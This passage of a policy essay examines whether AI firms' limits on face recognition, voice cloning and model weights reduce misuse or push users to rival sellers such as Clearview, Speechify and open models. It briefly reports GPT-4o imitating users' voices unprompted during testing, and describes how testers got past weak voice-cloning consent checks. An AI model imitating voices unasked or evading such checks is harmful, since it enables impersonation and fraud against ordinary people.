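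The contract is harder to reconcile with IBM's reasons for writing the letter. The Home Office platform does one-to-many matching, which IBM described in September 2020 as the type of face recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Krishna's letter had also disappeared from IBM's website by the time the company won the contract. TechSpot found from archived copies that IBM seems to have removed it in early 2022, more than a year earlier.

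### Amazon's and Microsoft's limits on the police

Amazon followed IBM two days later, announcing on 10 June 2020 a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition technology. It made an exception for organisations that use Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass a law. Congress did not pass one, and on 18 May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely (ACLU, 2021).

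S.T.O.P.'s January 2024 accusation against Amazon concerned an FBI project called Project Tyr, which was just starting. The project's entry in the Justice Department's list of AI projects described software that the FBI would adapt to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos, but did not mention faces. FedScoop asked the department and Amazon whether the FBI would have access to face recognition, and neither gave a clear answer.

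The FBI's Rekognition project may not have involved faces. Rekognition has separate functions for recognising objects and analysing faces, and a customer needs permission for each, so an agency could use the service to look for guns without being able to search for a person. But FedScoop cites a 2019 report that the FBI had begun testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video in 2018, before the moratorium.

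Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium and pointed to its terms of service, which limit the moratorium to criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of those terms. The 24 June 2020 copy did not mention the moratorium. The limit to criminal investigations first appeared in the 26 June copy, sixteen days after Amazon announced the moratorium.

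So the narrower reading predates 2024, and Amazon did not invent it to excuse the FBI project. But most people had heard only the announcement, which had no such limit. Computer Weekly also asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies and whether local police could access the face search through the FBI, but Amazon's reply addressed neither question.

In June 2020 Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on the subject. By 2023 Microsoft stated on its website that it prohibited use of the face service "by or for state or local police in the US", which did not cover federal agencies such as the FBI.

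In June 2022, Microsoft began screening all its face recognition customers, whether or not they worked with the police. It also withdrew functions meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from a face, citing privacy, the lack of agreement about what an emotion is, and the risk that customers would use the results to discriminate. It kept these functions for a few controlled uses that help people with disabilities, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. Seeing AI is a narrow version in the strictest sense, because Microsoft itself decides what the app does with the results.

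Language models that can interpret pictures offered another way to get face recognition. In May 2024 Microsoft changed its rules for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it rents out OpenAI's models. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported that the new rules barred American police departments from using the service for face recognition, and barred police anywhere in the world from using it to identify people in real time through body-worn or dashboard cameras. An earlier version had prohibited all customers from identifying people by their faces, so the change may have allowed some foreign police forces to do things they previously could not.

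### How little police business the companies gave up

A restriction can send customers to other sellers only if it turns away people who would otherwise have bought. Google had no such customers. Brad Smith said in June 2020 that Microsoft had not been selling face recognition to law enforcement (Michigan Public, 2020). Microsoft had turned down at least one request, from a California police department that wanted real-time recognition on its body-worn and dashboard cameras.

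Amazon's best-known police customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, and the FBI had tested Amazon's system. Neither Amazon nor IBM published a count of its police customers, so the number of agencies each company turned away is unknown.

The restrictions therefore had few known customers to displace, so rivals' sales afterwards may not show whether the restrictions mattered. The companies might have sold far more to the police after 2020 if they had stayed in the market. Amazon and Microsoft already ran cloud services for many public agencies, and either could have added face recognition to an existing bill. Their absence may have kept prices higher and slowed adoption, as Christensen's argument about additional arms suppliers would predict. Records of customers who switched sellers would not show this effect.

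### Clearview AI

When people say that other sellers filled the gap, they most often mean Clearview AI. It has collected photographs from social media and other websites, and police can search them for a face. Rekognition customers have to supply their own gallery, such as a sheriff's office's booking photos. Clearview supplies the gallery along with the search software, and most of the people in it have probably never had anything to do with the police.

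Clearview grew quickly after 2020. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, told the BBC that police had run a million searches by March 2023. By June 2024 the figure was 2 million, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. If both numbers are running totals, police ran as many searches in those 15 months as in all the company's earlier years. Clearview's database grew from 40 billion images in November 2023 to 50 billion by June 2024 and 60 billion by February 2025.

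Both numbers come from Clearview. The image count measures how much the company has scraped from the internet, and it can rise without any new customers. The search count is a better measure of use, but it doesn't distinguish a murder investigation from an officer looking up an acquaintance. Neither figure shows what the same officers would have done if Amazon had kept selling to them.

Clearview AI's federal business developed later. In February 2025, Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs* reported that the company had $16 million in annual recurring revenue but no profit. It had many contracts with local police but had struggled for four years to win over federal agencies. Hal Lambert, one of its new chief executives, had raised funds for Donald Trump and expected opportunities with the new administration.

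He was right. In September 2025 the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay Clearview $9.2 million, more than half of that annual revenue. Customs and Border Protection signed a $225,000 contract with the company in February 2026. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *HSI*, a record of the ICE contract and later developments, notes that the second contract gives access to face searches to intelligence analysts at the agency's National Targeting Center. The analysts are expected to use the searches in their daily work, not only for investigations. The record also cites a January 2026 *Washington Post* report that immigration officers had scanned citizens' faces and used surveillance tools to monitor anti-ICE protesters. This is close to what the ACLU and its allies feared when they wrote to Google in 2019.

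The Bureau of Indian Affairs, which polices parts of Native American territory, is a smaller Clearview customer. Kimery (September 2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the bureau planned to buy six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations without inviting other bidders. The bureau's records showed that Clearview was already in operation there months earlier.

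### Why Clearview's growth does not prove displacement

The timing does not fit well with the idea that Clearview filled the gap. Reports that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Justice Department were using Clearview appeared in February 2020, more than three months before IBM's letter. If the big companies' withdrawal had pushed federal agencies towards Clearview, its federal sales should have risen soon afterwards. Instead, by Clearview's own account, the next four years were very difficult, which Lambert blamed on lawsuits.

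Another, simpler explanation for the federal boom is ICE's larger budget. Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026) reported that ICE had a budget of $28.7 billion for 2025, nearly three times that of 2024. The Clearview contract amounts to about 0.03 percent of the 2025 budget. With so much new money and an order to find more people, ICE would probably have bought more surveillance technology whatever Amazon had done in 2020.

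The restrictions also did not clearly apply to these buyers. Microsoft's police ban covers state and local forces. Amazon's covers "police departments" and makes an exception for missing persons cases, which is why the Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted its accounts. Amazon's restrictions don't explain why an agency it was willing to serve went to Clearview. The agency may have preferred a product that comes with billions of photographs.

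Clearview's growth alone does not prove that the agencies cut off from Amazon's Rekognition in 2020 turned to other sellers. A better test would be to check how many of those agencies bought another face search within a year or two, and compare them with similar agencies that had never used Rekognition. Such purchases are most likely to appear among the contracts Clearview was signing with local police while its federal sales stalled. But with so few known customers to follow, the results might be inconclusive.

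The withdrawals did not deprive American law enforcement of face identification, because at least one company sold it before, during and after them. A company that hoped to keep the technology from the police by refusing to sell it would have failed. A company that wanted only to avoid taking part could have succeeded, while one that wanted to give legislators time could have been disappointed.

If some police forces did switch from Rekognition to Clearview, the harm from each search may have risen, which would mean a *q* above 1 in the formula for the harm that remains after a restriction. A search of a county's booking photographs can wrongly match only people the county has arrested. Clearview searches 60 billion images from the internet, so it can wrongly match almost anyone, and it can also identify a protester with no police record.

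Switching sellers could also have made searches more accurate. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of Congress with police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members, disproportionately people of colour. Amazon responded to such criticism by saying that users had to set a suitable similarity threshold. According to FedScoop, however, Amazon had not submitted its algorithms to the government institute that tests face recognition software. A more accurate substitute would lead to fewer wrongful arrests, but it would also make it easier for a government to track the person it is looking for.

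### A court settlement and the sites that anyone can use

Clearview stopped selling to most private customers because the ACLU and other groups sued it under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting measurements of their faces. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database, and a five-year ban on giving access to state and local police in Illinois.

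The result resembles vetted access, with government agencies as the approved customers. Unlike Amazon, Clearview cannot loosen the limit by changing its own terms, and the people who sued can go back to court if it breaks the agreement. The settlement protects people from a shop or a stranger with a Clearview account, but outside Illinois it does not restrict use by the police, who were already Clearview's main market.

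In a separate class action, Clearview agreed to give the people whose faces it had collected a 23 percent stake in the company. Their lawyers accepted the stake because they thought legal fees might bankrupt Clearview before a trial. Under the deal, people who objected to Clearview's use of their photographs would profit when the company sells more searches, and some of those affected have fought the deal.

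Private individuals whom Clearview can't serve can use several websites that offer face searches to the public. On PimEyes, one of the best known, a visitor uploads a photograph and sees other pictures of the same face from across the internet. Paying users can follow links to the pages where the pictures appeared, which often reveal the person's name. PimEyes tells people to search only for themselves, but this rule, like Amazon's rule for police, depends on users complying, so a stalker can easily break it.

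In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined PimEyes with camera glasses and a language model, and used them to look up the names of strangers they met in public. They chose not to release their software, although anyone with similar skills could have built it from products already on sale.

PimEyes was running years before the Clearview settlement, so the settlement did not create it, but it weakens the protection the settlement offers. Someone who wants to identify one person from a good photograph may not need Clearview, but a public website would be a poor replacement for a company that wants to run thousands of searches a day.

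### The specialists who never left

Public debate about the four large American companies tends to overlook the firms that specialise in face recognition. In Britain, police mainly use software from NEC of Japan, Cognitec of Germany and Idemia of France, according to POST, Parliament's office for science and technology. Officers compare pictures from security cameras, phones and social media with a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales also used live recognition, which checks people's faces as they walk past a camera.

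Cognitec's algorithm searches the national police database, NEC's handles live recognition, and Idemia's is to run a new national face-matching service, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In tests, Cognitec's algorithm performed differently by gender, skin colour and age at one of the thresholds examined. Idemia's algorithm found the right person every time in every group, with no false matches, across a range of thresholds.

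IBM seems to be building its platform around a face recognition algorithm that Idemia supplies. The 2023 contract notice describes the platform as software that connects to separate matching engines, and lists "strategic facial matching for law enforcement" among the project's aims. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) uses almost the same phrase for the service that Idemia's algorithm is meant to run. When IBM stopped selling its own face recognition software, a specialist could provide that part, and IBM could still earn money from the rest.

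According to the contract notice, the Home Office received two bids, so at least one other company was ready to do the work. Such direct evidence about substitutes is rare. If IBM had read its promise more strictly and stayed out, the Home Office could probably have built the platform anyway, though perhaps later, at a higher price or to a lower standard. This is the most convincing form of the sceptics' argument, because the rival was bidding for the same contract, not just selling something similar. It is less clear that the episode counts as displaced *misuse*, because British police and immigration officers use face matching under public authority, and people disagree about which of those uses are abuses.

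Police departments that no vendor will serve, or that can't afford one, might get face recognition from the federal government instead. In June 2026, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* reported that ICE wanted to give its own face recognition tool to thousands of police officers. Neither Amazon's moratorium nor a contract that binds only the first buyer would prevent this.

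### Flock's promise and VIDIZMO's offer

The newest test involves Flock Safety, a camera maker that sells automatic licence-plate readers to thousands of American law enforcement agencies, which can search one another's records. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in a 2026 video, "We will not add facial recognition to our devices". The company's *Answering Common Questions About Flock* also rules out predictive policing and demographic profiling.

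Flock has promised not to include face recognition, but police can use its cameras to follow people by other methods. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People Not Cars* describes a feature that lets officers type a description of a person and search footage from some of Flock's cameras, sometimes many hundreds at once. Some searches have mentioned a person's race or signs of their political views. An older Flock statement, reproduced by the City of Bloomington in Illinois, said the company would never include face recognition "or footage of passerby or pedestrians". Flock still excludes face recognition, but some of its cameras now record people on foot.

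The promise also applies only to Flock's own products. In May 2026 a salesperson from VIDIZMO, a video analysis company, emailed the deputy police chief of Johnson City, Tennessee. The salesperson wrote that VIDIZMO could combine Flock's data with body-worn camera footage and let investigators search all of it "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds". *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition* (Koebler, 2026) reported on 29 September that a local group that opposes Flock had obtained the email through a public records request.

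A police department would download clips from Flock's system and load them into VIDIZMO's, which compares faces with a watchlist the department has set up. VIDIZMO's chief executive, Nadeem Khan, told Koebler that an agency could import whatever it had exported "under its own authorized access", and that Flock had not been involved or informed.

Flock can't easily object to departments exporting footage to another company's system, because it says that its customers own what the cameras record. It adopted that principle to reassure cities that it won't exploit their data. In August, Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes* that Flock was shortening its standard data retention period from 30 days to seven. Officers will have to link each search to a case, and software will lock out users who behave suspiciously.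 These rules would limit how much footage a department could export later. But a department can keep evidence for longer if it belongs to a case, and Flock's audit tool can't record who searches a clip once it is in another company's system.

Flock could forbid such exports in its contracts or block the connection. Either step would weaken its customers' control over their own data, and might annoy departments that export clips for ordinary reasons, such as giving evidence to a prosecutor. A seller can more easily limit what a camera does than what happens to the pictures afterwards, because the latter requires supervising its customers.

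So far, VIDIZMO's offer is evidence that another seller could fill the gap, but not that customers have switched to it. Khan said his company had not run face recognition on footage from Flock cameras or built the tool to export the data, although it advertised the ability online. The company does sell face recognition for other video, and Khan said it "would love to do the integration". Nobody has shown how well it would work on pictures from Flock's licence plate cameras.

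Khan thinks Flock should offer face recognition itself, with privacy protections, because "this is the way the world is going". VIDIZMO has an obvious interest in that prediction. Its first known approach was to the Johnson City police, who told Koebler that they never took a call with the company.

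## Voice cloning and whether consent checks keep a product narrow

Google kept its celebrity tool narrow by controlling the gallery of faces it could match. A voice-cloning model has no gallery, so a company that sells cloning has to accept recordings from customers and decide whose voices they may copy. In 2023 OpenAI did not accept recordings for its voice product. By 2026 it accepted them from approved customers if the speaker also recorded a consent statement.

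### From six preset voices to custom ones

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. At first the public heard only voices that OpenAI had chosen, in ChatGPT from September 2023 and as six preset voices for developers from that November. A developer could use the presets without realising what the model behind them could do. Willison (2024) had built a tool that used them and was surprised to learn in June 2024 that each came from a 15-second sample of an actor.

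A few partners began privately testing OpenAI's voice cloning in late 2023, and OpenAI described their work in March 2024. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, used it to translate videos into other languages in the speaker's own voice. Doctors at a health system affiliated with Brown University used audio from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. OpenAI did not let the partners build tools that let individual users create their own voices, so every clone went through an organisation that OpenAI knew.

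OpenAI decided not to release cloning widely at that point. It said any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also urged banks and others to phase out voice-based authentication whether or not it ever released the model, apparently because it expected cloning to spread anyway.

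Newer models made the restriction harder to maintain, because a seller can't prevent cloning just by leaving out a way to upload recordings. With Voice Engine, OpenAI could control the output by supplying the recordings itself. GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, takes in speech and produces speech directly, so it receives the user's voice in every spoken conversation. In rare cases during testing, it imitated that voice without being asked, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in TechRadar's *It's not an echo*. OpenAI added a classifier that detects when the output departs from the authorised voices and ends the conversation.

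OpenAI later reported better behaviour from GPT-Live, its 2026 voice model. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the model as "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation when tested without the surrounding safeguards, but gives no numbers for this test.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to sell voice cloning. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to its Custom Voices product. The announcement was aimed at companies that wanted a distinctive voice for a customer support agent or brand avatar, and OpenAI still sold the product only to eligible customers. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live to outside developers in September 2026, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) told those who wanted a custom voice to contact the sales team.

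In autumn 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed two ways to create a voice. Any API customer could describe one in writing, for example as a calm adult voice with an American accent and a medium pitch. This required no recording and no consent, and an organisation could save up to 100 such voices. OpenAI told customers not to ask for a voice that imitated a named person or a fictional character, and it forbade children's voices. The second way, open only to eligible customers, was to clone a voice from a recording, with a limit of 20 voices per organisation. The documentation did not include the eligibility criteria.

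A written description is a poor way to copy a particular person's voice, because words like "smooth" and "mid-range" fit millions of voices. Generating voices from descriptions therefore adds variety without making cloning generally available. It would be of little use to a fraudster who wants to sound like somebody's grandson. A fraudster posing as a tax official doesn't need any particular voice, and could already have used one of the six presets in 2023.

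OpenAI's product has become much broader since then, but it is still not general. OpenAI used to limit the product by leaving out the cloning function, and now it relies on its vetting and on a consent check to make sure that the speaker agreed.

### What a spoken consent check can establish

Once OpenAI has approved a customer, the check has three steps:

1. The speaker records a fixed sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". OpenAI provides it in 16 languages and rejects a recording that departs from the script.
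2. The customer uploads a sample of the voice to be copied. It can last up to 60 seconds and must contain at least five seconds of actual speech.
3. OpenAI's system checks that the same person is speaking in both recordings. If the voices don't match, it rejects the request. If they do, the customer gets a synthetic voice that can read out new text.

The third step, like face verification, compares one recording with one other, and can establish that the two voices are alike. That is enough to stop someone from simply uploading a clip of a celebrity or a former partner. A customer who cloned somebody without permission would also probably leave a record, because customers can't create voices under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention setting, which limits what the company stores.

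But the check does not establish who the speaker is. The sentence contains no name, and the documentation describes no comparison with an identity document. A matching voice also cannot prove that the speaker took part knowingly and freely. Any check based on recordings becomes less reliable as synthetic speech gets harder to recognise.

The consent is broad. The sentence the speaker reads allows OpenAI to create a synthetic voice model, but it doesn't mention the customer or what the voice will say. An actor who has agreed to advertise a bank reads the same words as one who has agreed to read political messages. An actor's contract with the customer may be more specific, but OpenAI's consent check can't enforce it.

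Much of the protection must therefore come from vetting customers. If OpenAI approves only established companies, the consent check mainly has to catch careless or dishonest employees. It would have to stop professional fraudsters if OpenAI sold cloning to everyone, so a low rate of misuse among today's customers would not show that the check was good enough for a wider release.

The no-go list that OpenAI called for in 2024 would be a second barrier if the consent check failed. The 2026 documentation does not mention such a list.

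The check may also exclude some of the people who need cloning most. The patient in the 2024 trial had lost her fluent speech, and someone who can no longer speak can't read the consent sentence aloud. Another early partner, Dimagi, used Voice Engine to give community health workers feedback in languages including Swahili, which is not among the 16 languages the consent sentence is available in. OpenAI may make exceptions for such cases, but the documentation describes none.

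Microsoft asks for more information from speakers, who must state their first and last names and the name of the company that will use their recordings. The customer must also enter the speaker's and company's names when submitting the consent, and can't change them afterwards. If a dispute arises, Microsoft can see who supposedly agreed and which company they agreed to work with. That makes it harder for one company to rely on consent that a speaker gave to another. But the speaker's name is still only what somebody said in a recording, and Microsoft's consent statement doesn't limit what the cloned voice may say either.

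### What testers found at other sellers

Many companies sold voice cloning with weaker checks or none. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings, read the companies' privacy policies and sent each company questions. Some companies did not answer, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

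ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the researchers to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice, or to make a similar statement. IT Brew reported that the other two companies went further, with Descript asking for a recorded consent statement and Resemble AI asking for audio recorded in real time for the first clone. Both of those checks also had weaknesses.

Most of the companies knew little about their customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, Claburn reported in *The Register*. ElevenLabs charged $5 for access to cloning. That fee would do little to deter a fraudster, but the payment may help investigators trace one.

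A customer who ticks a box is only making a promise, as a police department does when it agrees to follow Amazon's terms. The test showed how easily one person could clone one colleague's voice, but not how many paying customers clone voices without permission. The six companies were also not a random sample of the market.

Sorting companies by their consent checks also leaves out other safeguards. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it screened customers, blocked clones of hundreds of public figures and attached signed data about the origin of its audio, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Blocking clones of public figures can't protect an ordinary person whose voice a fraudster wants to imitate to deceive that person's parents, and the signed data doesn't help someone who hears the audio over the phone.

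ElevenLabs has also supplied synthetic speech to Reality Defender, which sells software for spotting deepfakes. Reality Defender said that its training data had gained more than 295 hours of synthetic speech and that ElevenLabs' audio made up about a fifth of the total. Training on this audio should make detectors better at recognising ElevenLabs' clones, though not necessarily those from other models.

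Consumer Reports recommended that companies ask each speaker to record a unique consent statement. OpenAI instead has every speaker of a given language read the same sentence. Consumer Reports also recommended that companies collect payment card details, check who their customers are, and flag text that looks like a scam, such as a request for bail money. Flagging text could help even when the consent check fails, because it doesn't depend on whose voice is used.

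A later test suggests the industry has not solved the problem. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sent American regulators a complaint about Speechify that law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had prepared. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) says Speechify asked customers to tick a box and read a script aloud. The testers still cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and they found that neither step gave real assurance of consent. News reports on the 2025 test mention only the box, so Speechify may have added the script after that test.

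The testers then had Speechify's voices read messages based on known scams, including a plea from a grandchild who needs bail money. The service produced all of them. Cloning was available on a plan advertised at $19 a month but billed annually.

The complaint makes the case for legal action and does not include Speechify's response, but regulators could easily repeat its test. If the result holds, someone OpenAI's sales team turned away in the summer of 2026 could have bought voice cloning elsewhere with little more than an email address and a payment card.

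### A cloning model that anyone can download

Even if every seller had stronger consent checks, people could still clone voices with models they run themselves. In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-TTS, which can clone a voice from about three seconds of audio. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, alter and sell the model with few conditions. Even the larger version, with 1.7 billion weights, is small enough to run on a good home computer.

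In *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with services from ElevenLabs and MiniMax, using software to score how closely each clone resembled the original speaker, with 1 as the maximum. The best version of Qwen3-TTS scored highest in all ten languages. In English it scored 0.83, against 0.76 for MiniMax and 0.61 for ElevenLabs. The report describes no consent check or watermark.

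The developers produced these results themselves and did not test Qwen3-TTS against OpenAI's custom voices, so it isn't clear whether the free model matches what OpenAI withholds.

An independent test had less favorable results. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played three listeners pairs of clips from recorded meetings. Each pair contained a real clip and a clone saying the same words, and listeners had to pick the real one. If a clone were perfect, they would pick it half the time. Listeners mistook Qwen3-TTS clones for the real clip in 27 percent of pairs with one of its two cloning methods and 36 percent with the other. For each of three older open models, XTTS-v2, F5-TTS and Chatterbox, they did so in at most 9 percent of pairs.

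Three listeners are too few for precise estimates, and the test differs from a phone scam in important ways. The listeners knew one clip was fake and could replay both, while a frightened parent hears one voice once, over a phone line. But a parent knows their child's voice well, and the listeners did not know the speakers. Two of the listeners also found clones flatter than real people in emotional speech, which might give away a caller pretending to be in distress.

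Baroudi and colleagues also tried a widely available detector. They tested both cloning methods on four kinds of speech, and in seven of the eight comparisons the detector flagged real recordings at least as often as it flagged Qwen3-TTS clones. With one of the methods, it flagged 1 percent of the clones made from meeting recordings and 17 percent of the real clips. The detector was trained on a 2019 collection of fake speech. A newer one might do better, but a bank that used this one without modification would get almost no protection.

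Open models are still improving. Fraudsters may have only a noisy recording of the person they want to imitate, which makes cloning harder. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (July 2026) reported that Dots.TTS, another open model, scored 77 percent for similarity when cloning from noisy recordings, compared with 66 percent for Qwen3-TTS.

Some of the companies that restrict cloning on their own websites have also released open models. Resemble AI, one of the two sellers in the Consumer Reports test that had a further check, publishes Chatterbox. Microsoft, which requires its customers to record consent, has released a speech model called VibeVoice. The consent check on a company's hosted product doesn't protect anyone from people who run its open model.

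Most fraudsters probably had little need for open models in 2025, when several websites would clone a voice for anyone who ticked a box. Open models would matter more if regulators forced those websites to verify consent. In the earlier formula, the share of misusers who switch (*s*) would then depend on how many are willing to install software, or on whether somebody uses an open model to run a website without consent checks. The harm each one does after switching (*q*) could easily be above 1, because the clones would be about as good and no seller could trace the user.

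Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told Claburn that open-source cloning complicates matters but that pressing American companies to do better was still worthwhile. Her position is reasonable if many people who misuse voice cloning are opportunists who would give up at the first real obstacle.

### What the fraud figures count

The most direct official figure on voice-clone fraud is for "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. They accounted for only about 0.6 percent of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Distress scams cost just over $5 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI that year, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Investment fraud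 accounted for $632 million of the losses.

The $5 million figure depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. A victim who never suspected a clone would not mention AI, and a victim who blames AI may have heard a human impostor over a bad line. The FBI said its AI totals may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The figure also covers only one recognisable kind of scam. Cloned voices may play a part in other categories, such as investment scams with fake celebrity endorsements, so the $5 million is not an estimate of total losses from cloning.

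People discussing voice cloning often cite a much larger figure, the $3.5 billion that Americans told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) they lost to impostor scams in 2025. That is nearly three times as much as in 2020. Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites this figure in its case against Speechify. But it covers all impostor scams, including those carried out by text message, by email or in the scammer's own voice. The FTC's total for 2023 was $2.7 billion, so reported losses rose by about 30 percent in two years. Cloning became cheaper and better over the same period, but we can't tell from the totals how much of the increase it caused.

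Surveys suggest that attempted voice-cloning scams are common. In a 2023 McAfee survey of 7,000 people, a quarter said they had experienced one or knew somebody who had. But McAfee sells protection against online threats, several respondents may have had the same acquaintance in mind, and respondents had to judge for themselves whether a voice was cloned.

Surveys can capture attempts that loss figures miss. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a tearful caller who posed as his son and said he was in jail after a car accident. Another caller told Schildhorn to wire money. He was about to pay when his real son called, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Because he lost no money, a total of losses would not include his case. The tool the callers used is not identified in the account. A victim has no way to know which tool was used, and police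 can rarely examine an unrecorded call.

### The Biden robocall and OpenAI's restraint

People are more likely to identify the tool behind a cloned voice when many people receive the same recording. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary election. Biometric Update reported that ElevenLabs was "implicated". At the time, OpenAI sold developers only its six preset voices, which could not have produced the message in Biden's voice.

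A good consent check or a list of blocked public figures might have stopped the person who made that clone. ElevenLabs now says it has such a list. But in July 2026, two and a half years after this best-known case of political voice cloning, testers from the Consumer Federation of America repeated it with a commercial product. They used Speechify to clone Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone read the same message.

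The robocall is weak evidence of displacement. It shows that somebody could make a harmful clone while OpenAI was holding back, but not that the person wanted to use OpenAI's model and went elsewhere. OpenAI kept cloning out of its product, so its model was not used for the calls, but voters still received them.

The fraud figures don't show whether OpenAI's restraint had any effect, because the totals don't separate cases by the tool that made the voice. Like Google with face search, OpenAI had never sold the unrestricted capability, so there were no customers who lost access for researchers to follow. If OpenAI had added cloning to ChatGPT in 2023, cloning might have become cheaper and more familiar, and voice fraud might have grown faster. But other companies were already selling cloning to almost anyone, so the difference could also have been small.

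Sellers could supply some of the missing evidence. A company that watermarks its audio, as OpenAI did in its 2024 trial, can check whether a clip recorded by police or a bank came from its model. If several sellers checked the same collection of fraudulent clips, they could estimate how much misuse each product allows. The number of clips that no seller recognised would be a rough upper limit on the number made with open models.

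## Model weights and how much time withholding them buys

Anyone can now download a good voice-cloning model, so a seller's consent check stops only people who can't or won't run one themselves. Every company that keeps its weights private faces the same problem once someone else publishes comparable ones. It may not be able to withhold a capability permanently, but it can delay its spread. In three well-known early cases, the delay ranged from one week to more than two years.

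### GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a much smaller version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

By then a substitute existed. In August 2019, six months into the restriction, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a copy of the full model that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI made some use of the delay by developing a detector, published in November, that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. It also said it had found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions.

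OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3. From June 2020 it sold access to the model only through an interface, an arrangement Shevlane calls structured access. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, so training a copy cost far more than two graduates could raise. BLOOM, the first model of that size that anyone could download, came out in July 2022, 25 months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and generally did worse on tests. In February 2023 Meta reported that its much smaller LLaMA-13B beat the original GPT-3 on most tests. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT by then, so open models had caught up only with its 2020 product.

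Meta gave the LLaMA weights only to researchers it had approved. A week after Meta announced the model, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down but couldn't remove those on people's own computers. In July 2023 it let the public download a successor, Llama 2. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, calls the largest version of Llama 2 "the first open model that approached the frontier", meaning the best models of the time.

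Withholding the weights delayed copies of GPT-3 longer than copies of GPT-2 because GPT-3 was more expensive to reproduce. With LLaMA, the delay depended on every approved researcher keeping the weights private, so the cost of reproducing the model made no difference.

### How far behind open-weight models are now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. It used an index that combines the results of several tests into one score, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that high was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, had since reached 368.

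The lag of open-weight models depends on the date and the country. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day every day after that because nobody published a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The method covers only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

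In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI averaged the lag over the first five months of 2026 instead of measuring it on one day. The average gap on Epoch AI's own combined index was 8 points, or four months, compared with about 7 points and three months in October 2025.

These figures have a wide margin of error. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, a leading open model of April 2026, at 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval is almost 11 points wide, more than the average gap. Some of the error probably moves every model's score in the same direction, so it matters less in comparisons between models. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, gives a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap itself. If 8 points correspond to four months, that is very roughly three and a half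 to five and a half months.

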